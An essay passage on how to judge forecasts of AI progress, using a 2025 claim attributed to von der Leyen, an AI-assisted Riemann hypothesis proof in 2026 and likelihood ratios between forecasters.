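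Someone who announced in May 2025 that AI would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would have been right, but would have had almost no reason to believe it. In August 2026, with much better models available, Claude tried to prove it and failed. According to Mowshowitz, a Claude model asked about the chance of a proof within a particular 40-day window put it at 0.05%, and the proof was announced within that window. That estimate was badly overconfident, but a forecaster who had put the chance at a few per cent would have been sensible and unlucky.

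The outcome is evidence about the forecaster's judgement. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, the evidence favours the second person by 60 to 10, or 6 to 1, and if it doesn't, the first is favoured by 90 to 40, a little over 2 to 1. Multiplying these ratios over many forecasts makes it clear who is better. Researchers who keep predicting that mathematical milestones will arrive decades later than they do should therefore lose some credibility, even if each estimate looked reasonable.

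A correct forecast is good evidence of judgement only if the forecaster specified the event and its probability beforehand, and von der Leyen specified neither. Her claim was right on one reading and wrong on another, so her defenders and critics can each choose the reading they prefer now that the results are in. If she succeeded only on a reading chosen afterwards, that success is very weak evidence of good judgement.

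In May 2025, the Commission could have used METR's trend and the latest results of reasoning models to forecast that AI would probably match skilled people on many tests by the end of 2026. If it had explained why that progress might continue, the forecast would have been justified even if progress had then stalled. As far as anyone has reported, the Commission's reply to the ICCL contained no such argument.

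The scientists called the statement "inaccurate", which now looks wrong if the statement was about test performance and right if it was about human-level reasoning. They also called it "unscientific", and that criticism still holds because theorems that AI proved in 2026 could not have been evidence for the statement in May 2025.
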